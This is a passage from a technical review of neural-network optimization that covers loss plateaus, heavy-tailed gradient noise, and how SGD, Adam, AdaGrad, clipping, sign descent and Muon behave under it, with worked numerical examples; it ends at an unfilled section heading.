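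At a fixed batch size, raising the learning rate from 0.0003 to 0.002 lengthened the plateau from 2,100 to 7,550 steps, and at 0.005 the model never learned to use the selector. With batches of 32, the model needed 1.8 times as many examples to leave the plateau as with batches of 128. Sahasrabudhe attributes this to the shape of the loss surface. For K = 20, the largest curvature was about 2.8, while the curvature in the escape direction was only −0.005. Noise tends to push the parameters along the steep directions rather than the escape direction.

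This explanation is plausible but not well tested. Sahasrabudhe ran most settings with a single seed, and where there were three, the standard deviation of the waiting times was 22% to 71% of their mean. A spread that large could account for much of the batch-size effect. The learning-rate effect is larger, but changing the learning rate also changes the step length. Adding noise directly to the gradient would be a cleaner test.

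### How long escape takes

*Escape dynamics and implicit bias of one-pass SGD in overparameterized quadratic networks* (Bocchi, Regimbeau and colleagues, 2026) derives an explicit escape time for a simple case in which a student network with p hidden units learns to imitate a fixed teacher network with p* units. Each unit squares a weighted sum of N random inputs, and SGD uses each example only once.

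The student's weights quickly reach a certain size, and then the loss stalls because their directions are still unrelated to the teacher's. Each student unit's overlap with each teacher unit grows exponentially, but from a tiny random value of about 1/√N. With a small learning rate, the average relative reduction in the loss is

(4/N) · (e^(16t/p*) − 1) / (1 + 2/p* − p/(p + 2)),

where t is η/p times the number of examples per input dimension. Bocchi and colleagues increase η in proportion to p because numerical solutions of their equations showed that the best learning rate grows this way.

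With N = 10,000, η/p = 0.01 and three units in each network, the formula gives a 10% reduction after 1.05 million examples. Widening the student to 100 units lowers this only to 0.97 million, because p does not appear in the exponent. Using six units in each network raises it to 1.87 million. The number of examples needed therefore depends much more on the difficulty of the task than on the width of the student.

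The Hessian on this plateau has pp* negative eigenvalues, each equal to −8/(pp*) before rescaling η. For p = 6, p* = 3 and N = 10,000, there are about 3,300 flat directions for every escape direction.

Maleknia and Sato give the update equations for a two-unit tanh network but no formula for its escape time. If eᵢ is the error on example i, the first unit changes by

w₁ ← w₁ − (ηv₁/n) Σ eᵢxᵢ/cosh²(w₁xᵢ),

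v₁ ← v₁ − (η/n) Σ eᵢ tanh(w₁xᵢ),

and the second unit follows the same rule. The equations show several ways to stall. A small v₁ slows w₁, a small w₁ slows v₁, and a large w₁ saturates the unit. In runs of two million steps on 100 examples, the parameters first approached the region where one unit is redundant, which produced a plateau, and later moved close to the best solution. Maleknia and Sato also cite earlier work in which a certain range of sampling noise lengthened the plateau by making the two units more alike.

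In Sahasrabudhe's transformer, the waiting time grew roughly as D^1.19, where D is the number of training examples. With 10,000 examples, it was about 1,600 steps whether K was 5 or 36. The formula is a fit to ten dataset sizes between 3,000 and 36,000, and no theory explains the exponent.

### Transformers that learn abruptly

In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) looked for features that such plateaus share across tasks. In their main task, a moving sum, the model reads 16 numbers, copies the first, and then outputs the sum of each neighboring pair modulo 17. They trained a one-layer transformer with one attention head, which controls how much each position draws on the others. Each Adam step used 256 new examples, so the model could not memorize a fixed dataset.

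The loss barely fell between about steps 50 and 150, then dropped suddenly. During the plateau, the model already got the first output right but tended to repeat one token in the rest. Within 50 steps, the share of outputs that matched the next one had risen to about 0.8. The internal vectors for different positions also became almost parallel, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.95. The partial solutions differed on other tasks.

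| Task | What the model does on the plateau |
|---|---|
| Moving sum, running sum | gets the first output right |
| Adding two numbers | gets the leading digit (0 or 1) right |
| Reordering a sequence | outputs the right tokens in the wrong order |
| Counting how often each token occurs | repeats one output |

Training a model to reverse or copy a sequence produced only a very short plateau in the loss. There was no visible plateau when the correct answer was the same token repeated 16 times.

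While the loss was flat, the attention head was gradually learning which positions to use. To test whether this was the bottleneck, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention on the correct positions by a constant during training. A factor of 10 shortened the plateau, and factors of 0.5 and 0.2 lengthened it. They also set some components to their final values and retrained the rest from scratch. There was no significant plateau when they did this with the attention map, but the plateau remained when they did it with the MLP (the layers that process each position separately) or with the embeddings and output layer.

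Similar repetition occurs early in the training of real language models. In four Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the similarity between internal vectors rose from 0.4–0.65 to above 0.9 within a few steps. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. These measurements show the same symptoms, but they don't establish that slow attention learning causes them in large models.

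### A failure of the optimizer or of the representation?

SGD also produced a plateau on the moving sum task, so Adam's update rule is not the cause. Supplying the attention map removes the plateau, so the model must lack a representation of which positions to combine. But the optimizer has to learn that representation from gradients, and one that learned attention faster would have a shorter plateau. Gopalani and Hu do not know why attention is slow to learn on these tasks.

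The loss sometimes stays nearly flat while the optimizer makes good progress. In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar (2026) trained two-layer ReLU networks from small initial weights on targets that depend on only a few directions in the input. To measure progress, Kumar repeatedly fitted a new output layer to the current hidden units, without using it in training. On one target, the error with this new layer fell from 0.829 to 0.455 in the first 200 updates, while the network's own loss stayed near 1. Kumar proved that such hidden progress occurs for a class of targets, assuming exact gradients and suitable widths, step sizes and initial weights.

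In other cases, no optimizer could lower the model's loss further. Linear networks trained on Sahasrabudhe's task stayed at log K permanently, because using the selector requires a nonlinear computation. By contrast, if lowering ε restarts progress in the same network on the same data, the optimizer caused the plateau.

### Telling a plateau from convergence

A flat loss curve and a small gradient can occur both on a plateau and at a final solution. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reduces a transformer to two parameters and finds a loss surface with two flat regions, the initial plateau and the final solution, separated by a sharp cliff.

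An easy first check is to compare the loss with that of a simple partial solution, such as always predicting the overall class frequencies. *Common-Mode Collapse and Recovery in Direct Feedback Alignment* (2026) counts a plateau when the smoothed loss stays within 3% of the loss from this constant prediction for at least 50 steps and accuracy is hardly better than guessing the most common class. The plateau ends when the loss falls below 90% of the constant prediction's loss. For later plateaus, the right comparison may be a model that ignores one part of the input, as with log K.

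Shuffling one part of the input among the examples in a batch shows whether the model has begun to use that part. In one of Sahasrabudhe's runs with K = 20, shuffling the selector began to raise the loss at about step 2,750, but the loss on unshuffled inputs did not fall until about step 8,700. Refitting the output layer, as Kumar did, can reveal progress even when the researcher does not know which part of the input matters.

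The direction of the updates is less conclusive. In Sahasrabudhe's runs, the cosine similarity between successive changes in the weights was about 0.04 on the plateau and 0.8 during the drop. A high value indicates steady movement, but a value near zero doesn't distinguish a plateau from a minimum, because noise around a minimum can also produce it. A negative eigenvalue of the Hessian is better evidence that the loss can still fall. Sahasrabudhe found one on the plateau and none after convergence. This test would miss the local minima formed by two identical units, where the smallest eigenvalue is zero. It would also miss an inactive ReLU unit, which contributes no curvature.

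It also helps to compare each layer's gradient with ε and to count the units that are inactive on a large sample of data. Another test is to continue training briefly from a checkpoint with a larger batch or a lower learning rate. If the loss drops at once and then levels off again, noise was probably keeping it high.

An optimizer is sometimes better off staying on a plateau. When Maleknia and Sato added noise to the training labels, the training loss also stayed flat near the best solution, and runs that moved past that point overfit. In grokking, test accuracy remains poor for a long time after the training loss is already low. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) analyzes one model of this delay and derives that its length is inversely proportional to the strength of the signal in the data, and that smaller initial weights add a logarithmic factor.

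None of these checks shows how much longer a plateau will last. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) describes transformers trained to predict cellular automata, patterns that evolve by simple local rules. In the hardest settings, the loss had not begun to fall when training ended after 10,000 steps.

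## Heavy-tailed gradient noise and what it does to each optimizer

In the plateau examples, a batch 100 times larger made the noise ten times smaller. This rule fails for heavy-tailed noise with infinite variance. Theorists instead describe the noise by its moments. It has a finite p-th moment if some constant σ satisfies

E‖g − ∇L(θ)‖ᵖ ≤ σᵖ

at every θ, where E stands for the average over random batches. With p = 2, this is the usual assumption of bounded variance. Results on heavy tails allow any p above 1 and up to 2, so the noise still has a mean but may have infinite variance.

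The tail index α describes how quickly outliers become rarer as they get larger. Nekrasova, Sidorov and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-L^α Noise, Strong Guarantees*, give the example of Pareto noise, whose size exceeds u with probability u^(−α) for any u above 1. At α = 1.5, one draw in a thousand exceeds 100 and one in a million exceeds 10,000. The p-th moment, which is the average of the size raised to the power p, equals α/(α − p) for p below α and is infinite otherwise. At α = 1.5, it is 3 for p = 1 and 15 for p = 1.4. To cover the case p = α as well, Nekrasova and colleagues replace the moment condition with the condition that the noise exceeds u with probability at most (σ/u)^α.

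### Larger batches help less

Stable distributions are the simplest case for studying batches, because averaging does not change their shape. The average of B independent draws has the same distribution as a single draw multiplied by B^(1/α − 1). The Gaussian is the stable distribution with α = 2, and the Cauchy has α = 1.

| Tail index α | Noise reduction from a batch of 1,000 | Batch needed for a tenfold reduction |
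|---|---|---|
| 2 (Gaussian) | 32-fold | 100 |
| 1.5 | 10-fold | 1,000 |
| 1.2 | 3.2-fold | 1,000,000 |
| 1 (Cauchy) | none | no batch is large enough |

When α is below 2, the largest outlier dominates the average. The largest of B draws is typically about B^(1/α) in size, and averaging divides it by B. At α = 1.5, the largest of 1,000 draws is about 100, so it adds about 0.1 to the average.

A similar limit holds for any noise with a finite p-th moment. In *Why is Normalization Preferred?*, Fang, Demmel and Lavaei (2026) prove an inequality which implies that the average size of the noise in a batch of B independent examples is at most 2^(2/p − 1) · σ · B^(−(p−1)/p). At p = 1.5 this is 1.26σ/B^(1/3), so a batch of 1,000 again gives about a tenfold reduction.

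### One outlier in each optimizer

Suppose the gradient for one parameter has been 1 for a long time, is −1,000 for one batch, and then returns to 1. The table shows how far this outlier moves the parameter in the wrong direction. Methods that clip use a threshold of 1.

| Method | Wrong-way movement at once | In total | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 1,000η | 1,000η | normal |
| SGD with momentum, β = 0.9 | 100η | 1,000η | normal |
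| SGD with clipping | η | η | normal |
| Adam, β₁ = 0.9, β₂ = 0.999 | 3.2η | 32η | 32 times too short at first |
| Adam with clipping | 0.1η | η | normal |
| Sign descent | η | η | normal |
| Sign descent with momentum, β = 0.9 | η | 44η | normal |

SGD takes a step proportional to the outlier gradient. Momentum only spreads the same movement over several steps. Clipped SGD moves by at most the learning rate η times the clipping threshold.

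In Adam, the outlier raises v to about 1,000, as a jump in the gradient did at a cliff, so √v becomes 31.6. The outlier enters the momentum average m with a weight of 0.1, which then shrinks by a tenth per step. These weights add up to 1, so the outlier moves the parameter by a total of 1,000η/31.6, or about 32η. Once it has faded from m, the steps point the right way again but are about 32 times too short, and they take 6,900 steps to return to 71% of their normal length. The whole recovery loses about 5,600 normal steps' worth of progress, far more than the 32 lost to the initial movement in the wrong direction.

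With β₂ = 0.95, the same outlier moves the parameter by only 6η, and v is close to normal again after about 210 steps. A lower β₂ therefore helps v recover from outliers sooner and also makes a stale v less likely.

Sign descent limits the length of each step, but with momentum the outlier can determine the direction of many steps. In this example, the outlier makes the momentum average negative for 44 steps. Muon on a 1×1 matrix behaves the same way, and with its common setting of β = 0.95 it takes 77 steps in the wrong direction.

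### When plain SGD still converges

On the quadratic loss ½x², SGD with infinite-variance noise has an infinite expected loss after one step, however small the learning rate η is. The step subtracts η times the noise from x, the loss squares the result, and the average of the squared noise is infinite. Theorists mean this when they say that SGD diverges under heavy-tailed noise.

In a typical run on the bowl with stable noise at α = 1.5, x ends up jittering around the minimum instead of diverging. The scale of the jitter is proportional to η^(1/3), so cutting the learning rate by a factor of 1,000 makes the jitter ten times smaller. With Gaussian noise, the same cut would make it 32 times smaller.

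The expected loss is also finite if the slope of the surface is bounded. On |x|, a displacement of 1,000 from the minimum raises the loss by 1,000, compared with 500,000 on x²/2, so the noise only needs a finite mean. This helps explain two recent proofs, by Fatkhullin and colleagues and by Liu, that plain SGD can converge at the optimal rate under heavy-tailed noise. Yu, Tao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* that both proofs assume a finite p-th moment for the batch gradient itself, not just for the noise. This assumption implies that the true gradient is bounded, which rules out losses such as x²/2 on an unbounded domain.

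### The best possible rate

On smooth but not necessarily convex surfaces, the best guarantee after T steps is an average gradient norm on the order of

T^(−(p−1)/(3p−2)).

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2020 that clipped SGD reaches this rate and that the rate is optimal in the worst case, according to Yu and colleagues. Reaching it requires choosing the learning rate, and the clipping threshold or momentum, to suit the curvature, the noise level and p. Fang and colleagues also analyze normalized SGD with η = T^(−3/4) and β = 1 − T^(−1/2), settings that don't depend on any of these constants. The exponent is then (p−1)/(2p). The table leaves out constant factors.

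| p | Rate with known constants | Steps for a gradient norm of 0.1 | Steps with unknown constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | T^(−1/4) | 10⁴ | 10⁴ |
| 1.5 | T^(−1/5) | 10⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 1.2 | T^(−1/8) | 10⁸ | 10¹² |

If the constants are known, halving the gradient norm takes 16 times as many steps at p = 2 and 32 times as many at p = 1.5.

The exponent comes from a trade-off between averaging and speed. Fang and colleagues study it for normalized SGD with momentum, and Hübler, Pethick and Sra (2026), in *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon*, do so for a wider class of methods. If a = 1 − β, the momentum averages about 1/a gradients. Up to constants and smaller terms, the average gradient norm is at most

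Δ/(ηT) + ηL/a + σ·a^((p−1)/p),

where Δ is the gap between the initial and the lowest loss and L is the limit on curvature. The first term is large if the steps are too short to close the gap. The second is the error from using gradients that are up to 1/a steps old. The third is the noise that remains after averaging, with the same exponent as for batches.

If Δ, L and σ are all 1, the best settings for a run of 100,000 steps at p = 1.5 are a = 0.001 and η = 0.0001, which make each of the three terms 0.1. At p = 2, each term is also 0.1 after 10,000 steps with a = 0.01 and η = 0.001. Heavier tails therefore require a longer average, which requires smaller steps. In the single-outlier example, sign descent with a = 0.001 takes one wrong step instead of 44.

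### Average runs and single runs

The guarantees above concern the expected gradient norm, an average over many runs. In *Tight Long-Term Tail Decay of (Clipped) SGD in Non-Convex Optimization*, Armacki, Bajović and colleagues (2026) argue that a guarantee for an individual run matters more for large models, because a single run can be extremely expensive. A high-probability guarantee bounds the error by ε in all but a fraction δ of runs.

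Markov's inequality turns a bound on the expected error into such a guarantee. For it to ensure that at most 1% of runs exceed ε, the expected error must be at most ε/100. If the expected error falls as 1/√T, this takes 10,000 times as many steps as reaching an expected error of ε. Better guarantees depend on δ only through powers of log(1/δ), which is 4.6 for δ = 1% and 9.2 for δ = 0.01%.

Armacki and colleagues instead fix a target error and study how quickly the probability of missing it falls. A run fails if it has not reached a squared gradient norm of ε within t steps. For clipped SGD with p between 1 and 2, they prove that the failure probability eventually falls roughly as exp(−C · t^(4(p−1)/(3p−2))/log t), where C depends on ε. At p = 1.5 the exponent of t is 0.8, while earlier results implied only 0.4. For plain SGD they prove a decay of about exp(−C · t/log t), but only for noise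 that never exceeds a fixed size. Both results assume a smooth surface with bounded gradients. They describe very long runs and don't give a usable failure probability for a run of a given length.

### Why Adam and AdaGrad need clipping

Adam's division by √v resembles clipping, but in the worst case it doesn't give a good guarantee for single runs when there are outliers. Chezhegov, Klyukin and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Clipping Improves Adam-Norm and AdaGrad-Norm when the Noise Is Heavy-Tailed*. Their counterexample works even on the one-dimensional Huber loss, a convex function that is a parabola near the minimum and a straight line farther out, with noise that has finite variance and occurs only at the first step.

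The mechanism is simplest in AdaGrad, because its sum of past squared gradients permanently includes every outlier. Suppose the slope is 1, the learning rate is 1 and the minimum is 10 away. Without noise, AdaGrad needs 33 steps. Noise with variance 1 can have an outlier of size 10 in one run out of 100, or of size 100 in one run out of 10,000. If the outlier comes on the first step, AdaGrad needs about 125 more steps in the first case and 1,025 in the second. A guarantee for 99.99% of runs must therefore allow about eight times as many steps as one for 99%. In general, the number of steps grows as 1/√δ instead of log(1/δ), where δ is the allowed probability of failure.

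The proof for Adam sets β₂ = 1 − 1/T, so the outlier stays in v for the whole run. With a fixed β₂ of 0.999, Adam recovers after several thousand steps, and the theorem does not apply. Theorists let β₂ approach 1 because, for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ below √β₂, there are problems on which Adam fails to converge.

Theorists often study delayed versions of both methods because they are easier to analyze. These versions divide by a denominator that does not yet include the current gradient. They have the opposite weakness, since an outlier moves the parameter before it raises the denominator. In the single-outlier example, delayed Adam would move by 100η at once instead of 3.2η.

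Clipping the gradient before it enters both m and v repairs these failures. It keeps an outlier from causing long steps through m or shortening later steps through v. Chezhegov and colleagues proved that, with this clipping, the number of steps depends on δ only through logarithms for 1 < p ≤ 2. Most of their results are for versions with one denominator for all parameters. For versions without the delay, they also assume that the loss never exceeds a fixed maximum. Their results for separate denominators, which ordinary Adam uses, cover only the delayed version without momentum.

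They also fine-tuned ALBERT, a small language model, 100 times with each method on two tasks. On CoLA, where the gradient noise had much heavier tails, Adam's validation loss varied widely between runs, and clipping narrowed the spread considerably. On RTE, clipping made little difference. These results agree with the theory, although the experiments clipped each layer separately, while the theorems mostly concern clipping by the norm of the whole gradient.

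### AdaGrad can learn the wrong geometry

With separate denominators, an outlier can also distort the relative step lengths of different parameters. Mazumder, Mohd and colleagues (2026), in *Why Clipping Matters in AdaGrad?*, show this on the loss

f(x₁, x₂) = ¼x₁⁴ + ½x₁² + 8x₂²,

starting from (2, 1) with a learning rate of 1. The true gradient there is (10, 16). AdaGrad adds 1 to each denominator, so without noise the first two denominators are 11 and 17, and both parameters converge.

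For a run of 1,001 steps, the construction adds a rare shock that makes the first gradient (32,000, 16). AdaGrad's denominators become 32,001 and 17. After the first step, the parameters are close to (1, 0.06), where the curvatures are 4 and 16. The second parameter quickly reaches its minimum, but the first moves by only about 0.00006 per step and ends the run at about 0.94. AdaGrad now takes much shorter steps in the flatter direction than in the steeper one, when preconditioning should do the opposite.

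Clipping the gradient norm at 20 would reduce the first denominator to 21, and both parameters would converge. Mazumder and colleagues prove that with suitable settings, clipped AdaGrad reaches an average squared gradient norm on the order of

d(√(log T) + log(1/δ))/√T

in all but a fraction δ of runs, where d is the number of parameters. The proof assumes noise with bounded variance and curvature that grows more slowly than the square of the gradient.

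In this construction, the shock that causes the failure occurs in about one run in a billion when the noise has variance 1. Even with a standard deviation of 100, the lower bound for a failure probability of 1% is only 33 steps. The example therefore shows how AdaGrad can fail and how this depends on δ, but not that AdaGrad often fails this way. Mazumder and colleagues did no experiments.

### A fixed threshold leaves an error

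For asymmetric noise with finite variance, the bias from clipping was on the order of σ²/c for a large threshold c. Nekrasova and colleagues extend the result to heavier tails. On smooth convex surfaces, clipped SGD that starts at distance R from the minimum can keep an excess loss on the order of

Rσ^α/c^(α−1),

however long it runs. At α = 2, halving this error takes twice the threshold. At α = 1.5, it takes four times the threshold. They also prove that no learning-rate schedule fixed in advance can remove the error in the worst case.

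The threshold therefore has to grow with the planned length of the run, T. If it is proportional to T^(1/α), the excess loss falls as T^(−(α−1)/α) up to logarithmic factors. At α = 1.5, the loss falls as T^(−1/3), and a run ten times longer needs a threshold about 4.6 times higher. In practice people usually keep a small, fixed threshold, which under this theory leaves an error if the noise is skewed.

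### Clipping each example before averaging

Ordinary clipping acts on the batch average, where an outlier may already have canceled the useful signal. If 999 examples have gradient 1 and one has gradient −1,000, the average is −0.001. Clipping this average to magnitude 1 leaves it unchanged, while clipping each example's gradient to magnitude 1 before averaging gives 0.998.

Nobile and Grohs (2026), in *Robust and Fast Training via Per-Sample Clipping*, proved that per-sample clipping can reach the optimal dependence on the number of examples, both in expectation and, up to logarithmic factors, with high probability. They assume a finite p-th moment for the gradient itself, a clipping threshold that rises from one example to the next within each batch, and larger batches for longer runs. With n examples, the mean squared error of the gradient estimate is at most 8σ²n^(−2(p−1)/p), whereas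 the error of a plain average can be infinite.

They trained AlexNet, an older image classifier, on CIFAR-100. Per-sample clipping reached a test accuracy of 64.6%, compared with 58.8% for ordinary clipping and 58.0% for no clipping, all with momentum. Each step with per-sample clipping took about 1.3 times as long, but it was still well ahead after equal training time. Ordinary clipping affected only 0.13% of the batch gradients, so it was nearly the same as no clipping.

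On GPT-2, per-sample clipping was too slow to be worthwhile. Large batches are often processed in parts, so Nobile and Grohs instead split each batch into 64 parts of eight sequences and clipped each part's gradient before adding the gradients up, which takes almost no extra time. With AdamW, this lowered the final validation loss at all three learning rates, but only by 0.006 to 0.009.

Clipping each example's gradient separately can also increase bias. With the four data points 1, 2, 3 and 10, clipping each example's gradient at 1 makes the optimizer settle at the median regardless of batch size, whereas larger batches reduce the bias of ordinary clipping.

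### Normalization and clipping with a preconditioner

Normalization needs no threshold, because it gives every step the same length. Fang and colleagues compare normalization with clipping when the optimizer also multiplies the gradient by a preconditioner D, as Adam does. D causes difficulty because it depends on the same noisy gradient that it multiplies.

Suppose the true gradient is 1 and the batch gradient is 11 or −9 with equal probability. If the preconditioner D is 0.5 in the first case and 1 in the second, the average preconditioned gradient is (5.5 − 9)/2 = −1.75, which has the wrong sign. Clipping the batch gradient to magnitude 5 changes the average to −1.25, which still has the wrong sign. Fang and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that clipping cannot remove the correlation between D and the noise.

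They prove that adding a preconditioner to normalization with momentum doesn't change the rate at which the expected gradient norm falls. They assume limited curvature, a finite p-th moment and a preconditioner whose condition number never exceeds some κ. The preconditioner does increase the bound by a factor of √κ. With κ = 100 the factor is 10, and at p = 1.5 offsetting that increase takes 100,000 times as many steps.

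The argument against clipping is weaker than the guarantee for normalization. It consists of a bound that no longer ensures progress and a single-step example, so it doesn't show that a complete run fails. Also, only the normalized method has momentum. In the numerical example, if D depends only on the current gradient, momentum with β = 0.9 changes the average from −1.75 to 0.5, which has the correct sign even without clipping or normalization. Fang and colleagues argue that momentum can't remove the correlation in general. They also say that clipping remains important in practice, and Chezhegov and colleagues show that it can work for particular preconditioners.

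### Sign methods

Sign descent normalizes each parameter's step separately. Yu and colleagues proved that both Lion, a related method with two momentum settings, and sign descent with momentum reach the optimal convergence rate in expectation. They assume the noise in each parameter's gradient has a finite p-th moment, but the noise may grow with that parameter's gradient, and the curvature may grow with the gradient too. If the noise grows this way, the proof requires a minimum batch size, which rises as p falls.

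These results are compatible with the earlier finding that sign descent drifts to the median and that Muon can fail to converge on skewed data, because in the proofs the momentum parameter β approaches 1 as the run gets longer. The optimizer therefore averages many gradients before it takes the sign. With a fixed β and a fixed batch size, the bias can remain.

Without such averaging, the noise has to be symmetric, but then even Cauchy noise is manageable. If the true gradient is 1 and the noise is Cauchy with scale 1, the sign of each sampled gradient is correct with probability 75%. Averaging a batch would not raise that probability. Armacki and colleagues cite earlier proofs that sign descent, clipping and normalization converge under symmetric noise even when its moments are infinite.

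Yu and colleagues present their theory as an explanation for why Lion and Muon outperform AdamW on language models, but it is only a partial explanation because the lower bounds for Adam apply without clipping, and people usually train language models using AdamW with clipping.

### Muon

Normalizing the whole gradient lets an outlier in one direction shrink the steps in all other directions. Muon sets every singular value to about 1, so the other directions keep their full steps.

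Hübler and colleagues measure this advantage with the nuclear norm of the gradient, which is the sum of its singular values. For an m×n weight matrix whose smaller dimension is k, they prove that Muon reaches an expected nuclear norm of ε with a number of examples on the order of

k · (ΔL/ε²) · (σ/ε)^(p/(p−1)).

Muon's bound contains a factor of k, where the existing guarantees for normalized SGD have k^((3p−2)/(2(p−1))). At k = 10,000 and p = 1.5, the factor is 10⁴ for Muon and 10¹⁰ for normalized SGD. Hübler and colleagues also prove that, for large enough matrices, no method that uses only gradients can improve on Muon's bound in the worst case. In one of their hard problems, each of k directions has a hidden sign, and a gradient only occasionally reveals one of them.

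The proof assumes exact normalization of the singular values, but real implementations approximate it. It also measures the noise level σ in the nuclear norm, which can be up to √k times as large as the ordinary norm, and this could cancel much of the advantage. In a language model with 70 million parameters, the measured ratios between the two norms were far below the worst case of about 22.5.

To test the theory, Hübler and colleagues trained this model on 1.4 billion tokens with a family of methods that includes normalized SGD and Muon. A parameter r sets how strongly the method evens out the singular values. If two singular values differ by a factor of 10,000, the corresponding parts of the step differ by a factor of 10,000^(1/(r−1)). The perplexities in the table are averages over three seeds, and lower is better.

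| r | Ratio between the two parts of the step | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 100,000,000 | 60.57 |
| 2 (normalized SGD) | 10,000 | 40.18 |
| 3 | 100 | 34.51 |
| 4 | 22 | 33.54 |
| 8 | 3.7 | 33.02 |
| ∞ (Muon) | 1 | 33.34 |

The theory predicts improvement up to about r = p/(p−1) and little or none beyond it. The curve flattens at about r = 3, which would correspond to p = 1.5. But this is indirect evidence about the noise, because evening out the singular values also helps when curvature differs between directions. Setting r = 8 worked slightly better than Muon, but it requires a full singular value decomposition at each step, which takes more computation than Muon's approximation.

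Hübler and colleagues also compared the noise in different kinds of layers. In the embedding and output layers, the noise suited the geometry of sign descent better than it suited Muon's. They suggest this may be why Adam works better for the embedding layers.

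## Whether real gradient noise is heavy-tailed and explains Adam's advantage

The theory of heavy-tailed noise matters in practice only if real gradients have outliers as often as the theory assumes. A finite sample can't prove that a variance is infinite, so researchers check whether measured noise looks more like a heavy-tailed distribution or a Gaussian. The answer depends on which noise values they include in the sample.

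### Estimating a tail index

Şimşekli, Gürbüzbalaban and colleagues (2019), in *On the Heavy-Tailed Theory of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Deep Neural Networks*, estimated the tail index α from how quickly sums of noise values grow. For symmetric stable noise, a sum of n independent draws is typically n^(1/α) times as large as a single draw. After dividing the noise values into groups of n and adding up each group, one can therefore calculate

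1/α = (average of log|sum| − average of log|value|) / log n.

This formula assumes independent draws from one stable distribution, but it returns a number even when the data don't fit that assumption. The table shows the results for groups of 100. "Typical" means the geometric mean.

| Noise values | Typical sum ÷ typical value | Estimated α |
|---|---|---|
| Independent Gaussian, all with the same scale | 10 | 2 |
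| Independent stable, α = 1.2 | 46 | 1.2 |
| Independent Gaussian, standard deviation 1 for half of each group and 0.01 for the other half | 71 | 1.08 |
| Gaussian, all values in a group identical | 100 | 1 |

The noise in the last two rows is Gaussian, with differing scales in one and correlated values in the other, yet the estimate suggests very heavy tails.

Both problems can affect the measurements by Şimşekli and colleagues, who pooled the noise of all parameters and all batches into one list. They trained image classifiers with plain SGD and repeated each experiment with three seeds. The estimated α was between 1.1 and 1.2 for fully connected networks, and between 1.0 and 1.1 for AlexNet once it was wide enough to perform well.

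They found that larger batches hardly changed the estimate, and took this as evidence against Gaussian noise. But a larger batch would not change the third row of the table either, because it shrinks all the noise by the same factor.

They also checked whether α stayed the same when they summed separate portions of the noise, as it should for a stable distribution. Networks trained on MNIST passed, while some trained on CIFAR-10 narrowly failed. The mixture in the third row could also pass this test. If each sum combines noise from the same parameter on two batches, both standard deviations grow by the same factor and the estimate stays at 1.08.

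### Noise in a whole batch and in a single parameter

Zhang, Karimireddy and colleagues (2019), in *Why are Adaptive Methods Good for Attention Models?*, treated the gradient noise in each batch as a single vector and measured its length. With the models fixed at their initial weights, the lengths clustered around their mean for ResNet-50 on ImageNet but had a long tail for BERT, a language model. BERT's estimated variance had still not stabilized when the sample size approached 10 million. During training, BERT's noise became more concentrated, while ResNet-50's hardly changed.

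They also found a likely reason for the disagreement with Şimşekli and colleagues. For AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the length of the noise vector looked Gaussian across batches, but the entries within a single noise vector had heavy tails. Heavy tails across entries can arise because some parameters have noisier gradients than others, even if no batch is an outlier.

To separate the effects of architecture and data, they tested an attention model and a version without attention on both Wikipedia text and random Gaussian inputs. The noise was heavy-tailed in every combination except the model without attention on Gaussian inputs, so either attention or text alone was enough to produce heavy tails.

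However, the length of the noise vector can hide outliers in individual parameters. Suppose a million parameters have independent noise of size 1, except that each has an outlier of size 100 in one batch out of 10,000. Each batch then has outliers in about 100 parameters, so the length varies by only a few percent. Adam rescales each parameter separately, so these outliers would still affect it.

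Battash and Lindenbaum (2023), in *Revisiting the Noise Model of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, therefore measured individual parameters across batches. They sampled 150 parameters from each of three image classifiers trained on the CINIC10 dataset with a batch size of 400. The table shows the average squared error of each fit, multiplied by 10.

| Network | Gaussian | Stable, one α for the network | Stable, separate α for each parameter |
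|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 1.39 | 1.55 | 0.65 |
| ResNet-34 | 1.58 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| ResNet-50 | 1.42 | 1.47 | 0.99 |

The stable distribution fitted best when each parameter had its own α. This is only moderate evidence for infinite variance, because the stable family includes the Gaussian and has an extra number to adjust. With one α for the whole network, the stable distribution fitted worse than a Gaussian in all three cases, which is a further reason to distrust pooled estimates.

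### Finite variance can still produce outliers

*Revisiting the Characteristics of Stochastic Gradient Noise and Dynamics* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2021) argues that apparent heavy tails come from batches that are too small. It proves that gradient noise in a feedforward network with common activations has finite variance if the data have finite fourth moments, as any finite dataset does. The average over a large enough batch is then close to Gaussian. In the paper's measurements, the share of weights with Gaussian noise rose with the batch size. The paper also cites a 2019 study by Panigrahi and colleagues that observed Gaussian noise at batch sizes above 500.

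The batch size needed to make gradient noise nearly Gaussian depends on the kurtosis of the per-example noise, which is its average fourth power after scaling to mean 0 and variance 1. The distance from a Gaussian is at most a constant times √(kurtosis/B), where B is the batch size. Suppose a parameter has a gradient of 1 when a certain word occurs, once in 10,000 examples, and 0 otherwise. Its variance is finite, but its kurtosis is about 10,000, so the bound is useful only for batches well above 10,000. With a batch of 500, the gradient is exactly zero about 95% of the time. Noise with finite variance can therefore still produce frequent outliers at realistic batch sizes, especially in language models.

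Gradient noise is often light-tailed, so Wang, Oh and Rhee (2021), in *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-Tailed Noise*, added heavy-tailed noise when training image classifiers. Combined with clipping, the added noise improved generalization.

In 2026, Yu and colleagues reported that GPT-2 pretraining agreed with their noise model, in which the noise may be heavy-tailed and may grow with the gradient. Such growth occurs even in linear regression. With error ½(θx − θ*x)², the gradient is (θ − θ*)x², so doubling the distance from the minimum doubles the noise. But their model only sets an upper limit on the noise, which light-tailed noise can also satisfy, so the agreement does not establish that the variance is infinite.

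The evidence for frequent outliers is stronger for language models than for image classifiers, but no measurement shows that the variance is infinite.

### Does heavy-tailed noise explain Adam's advantage?

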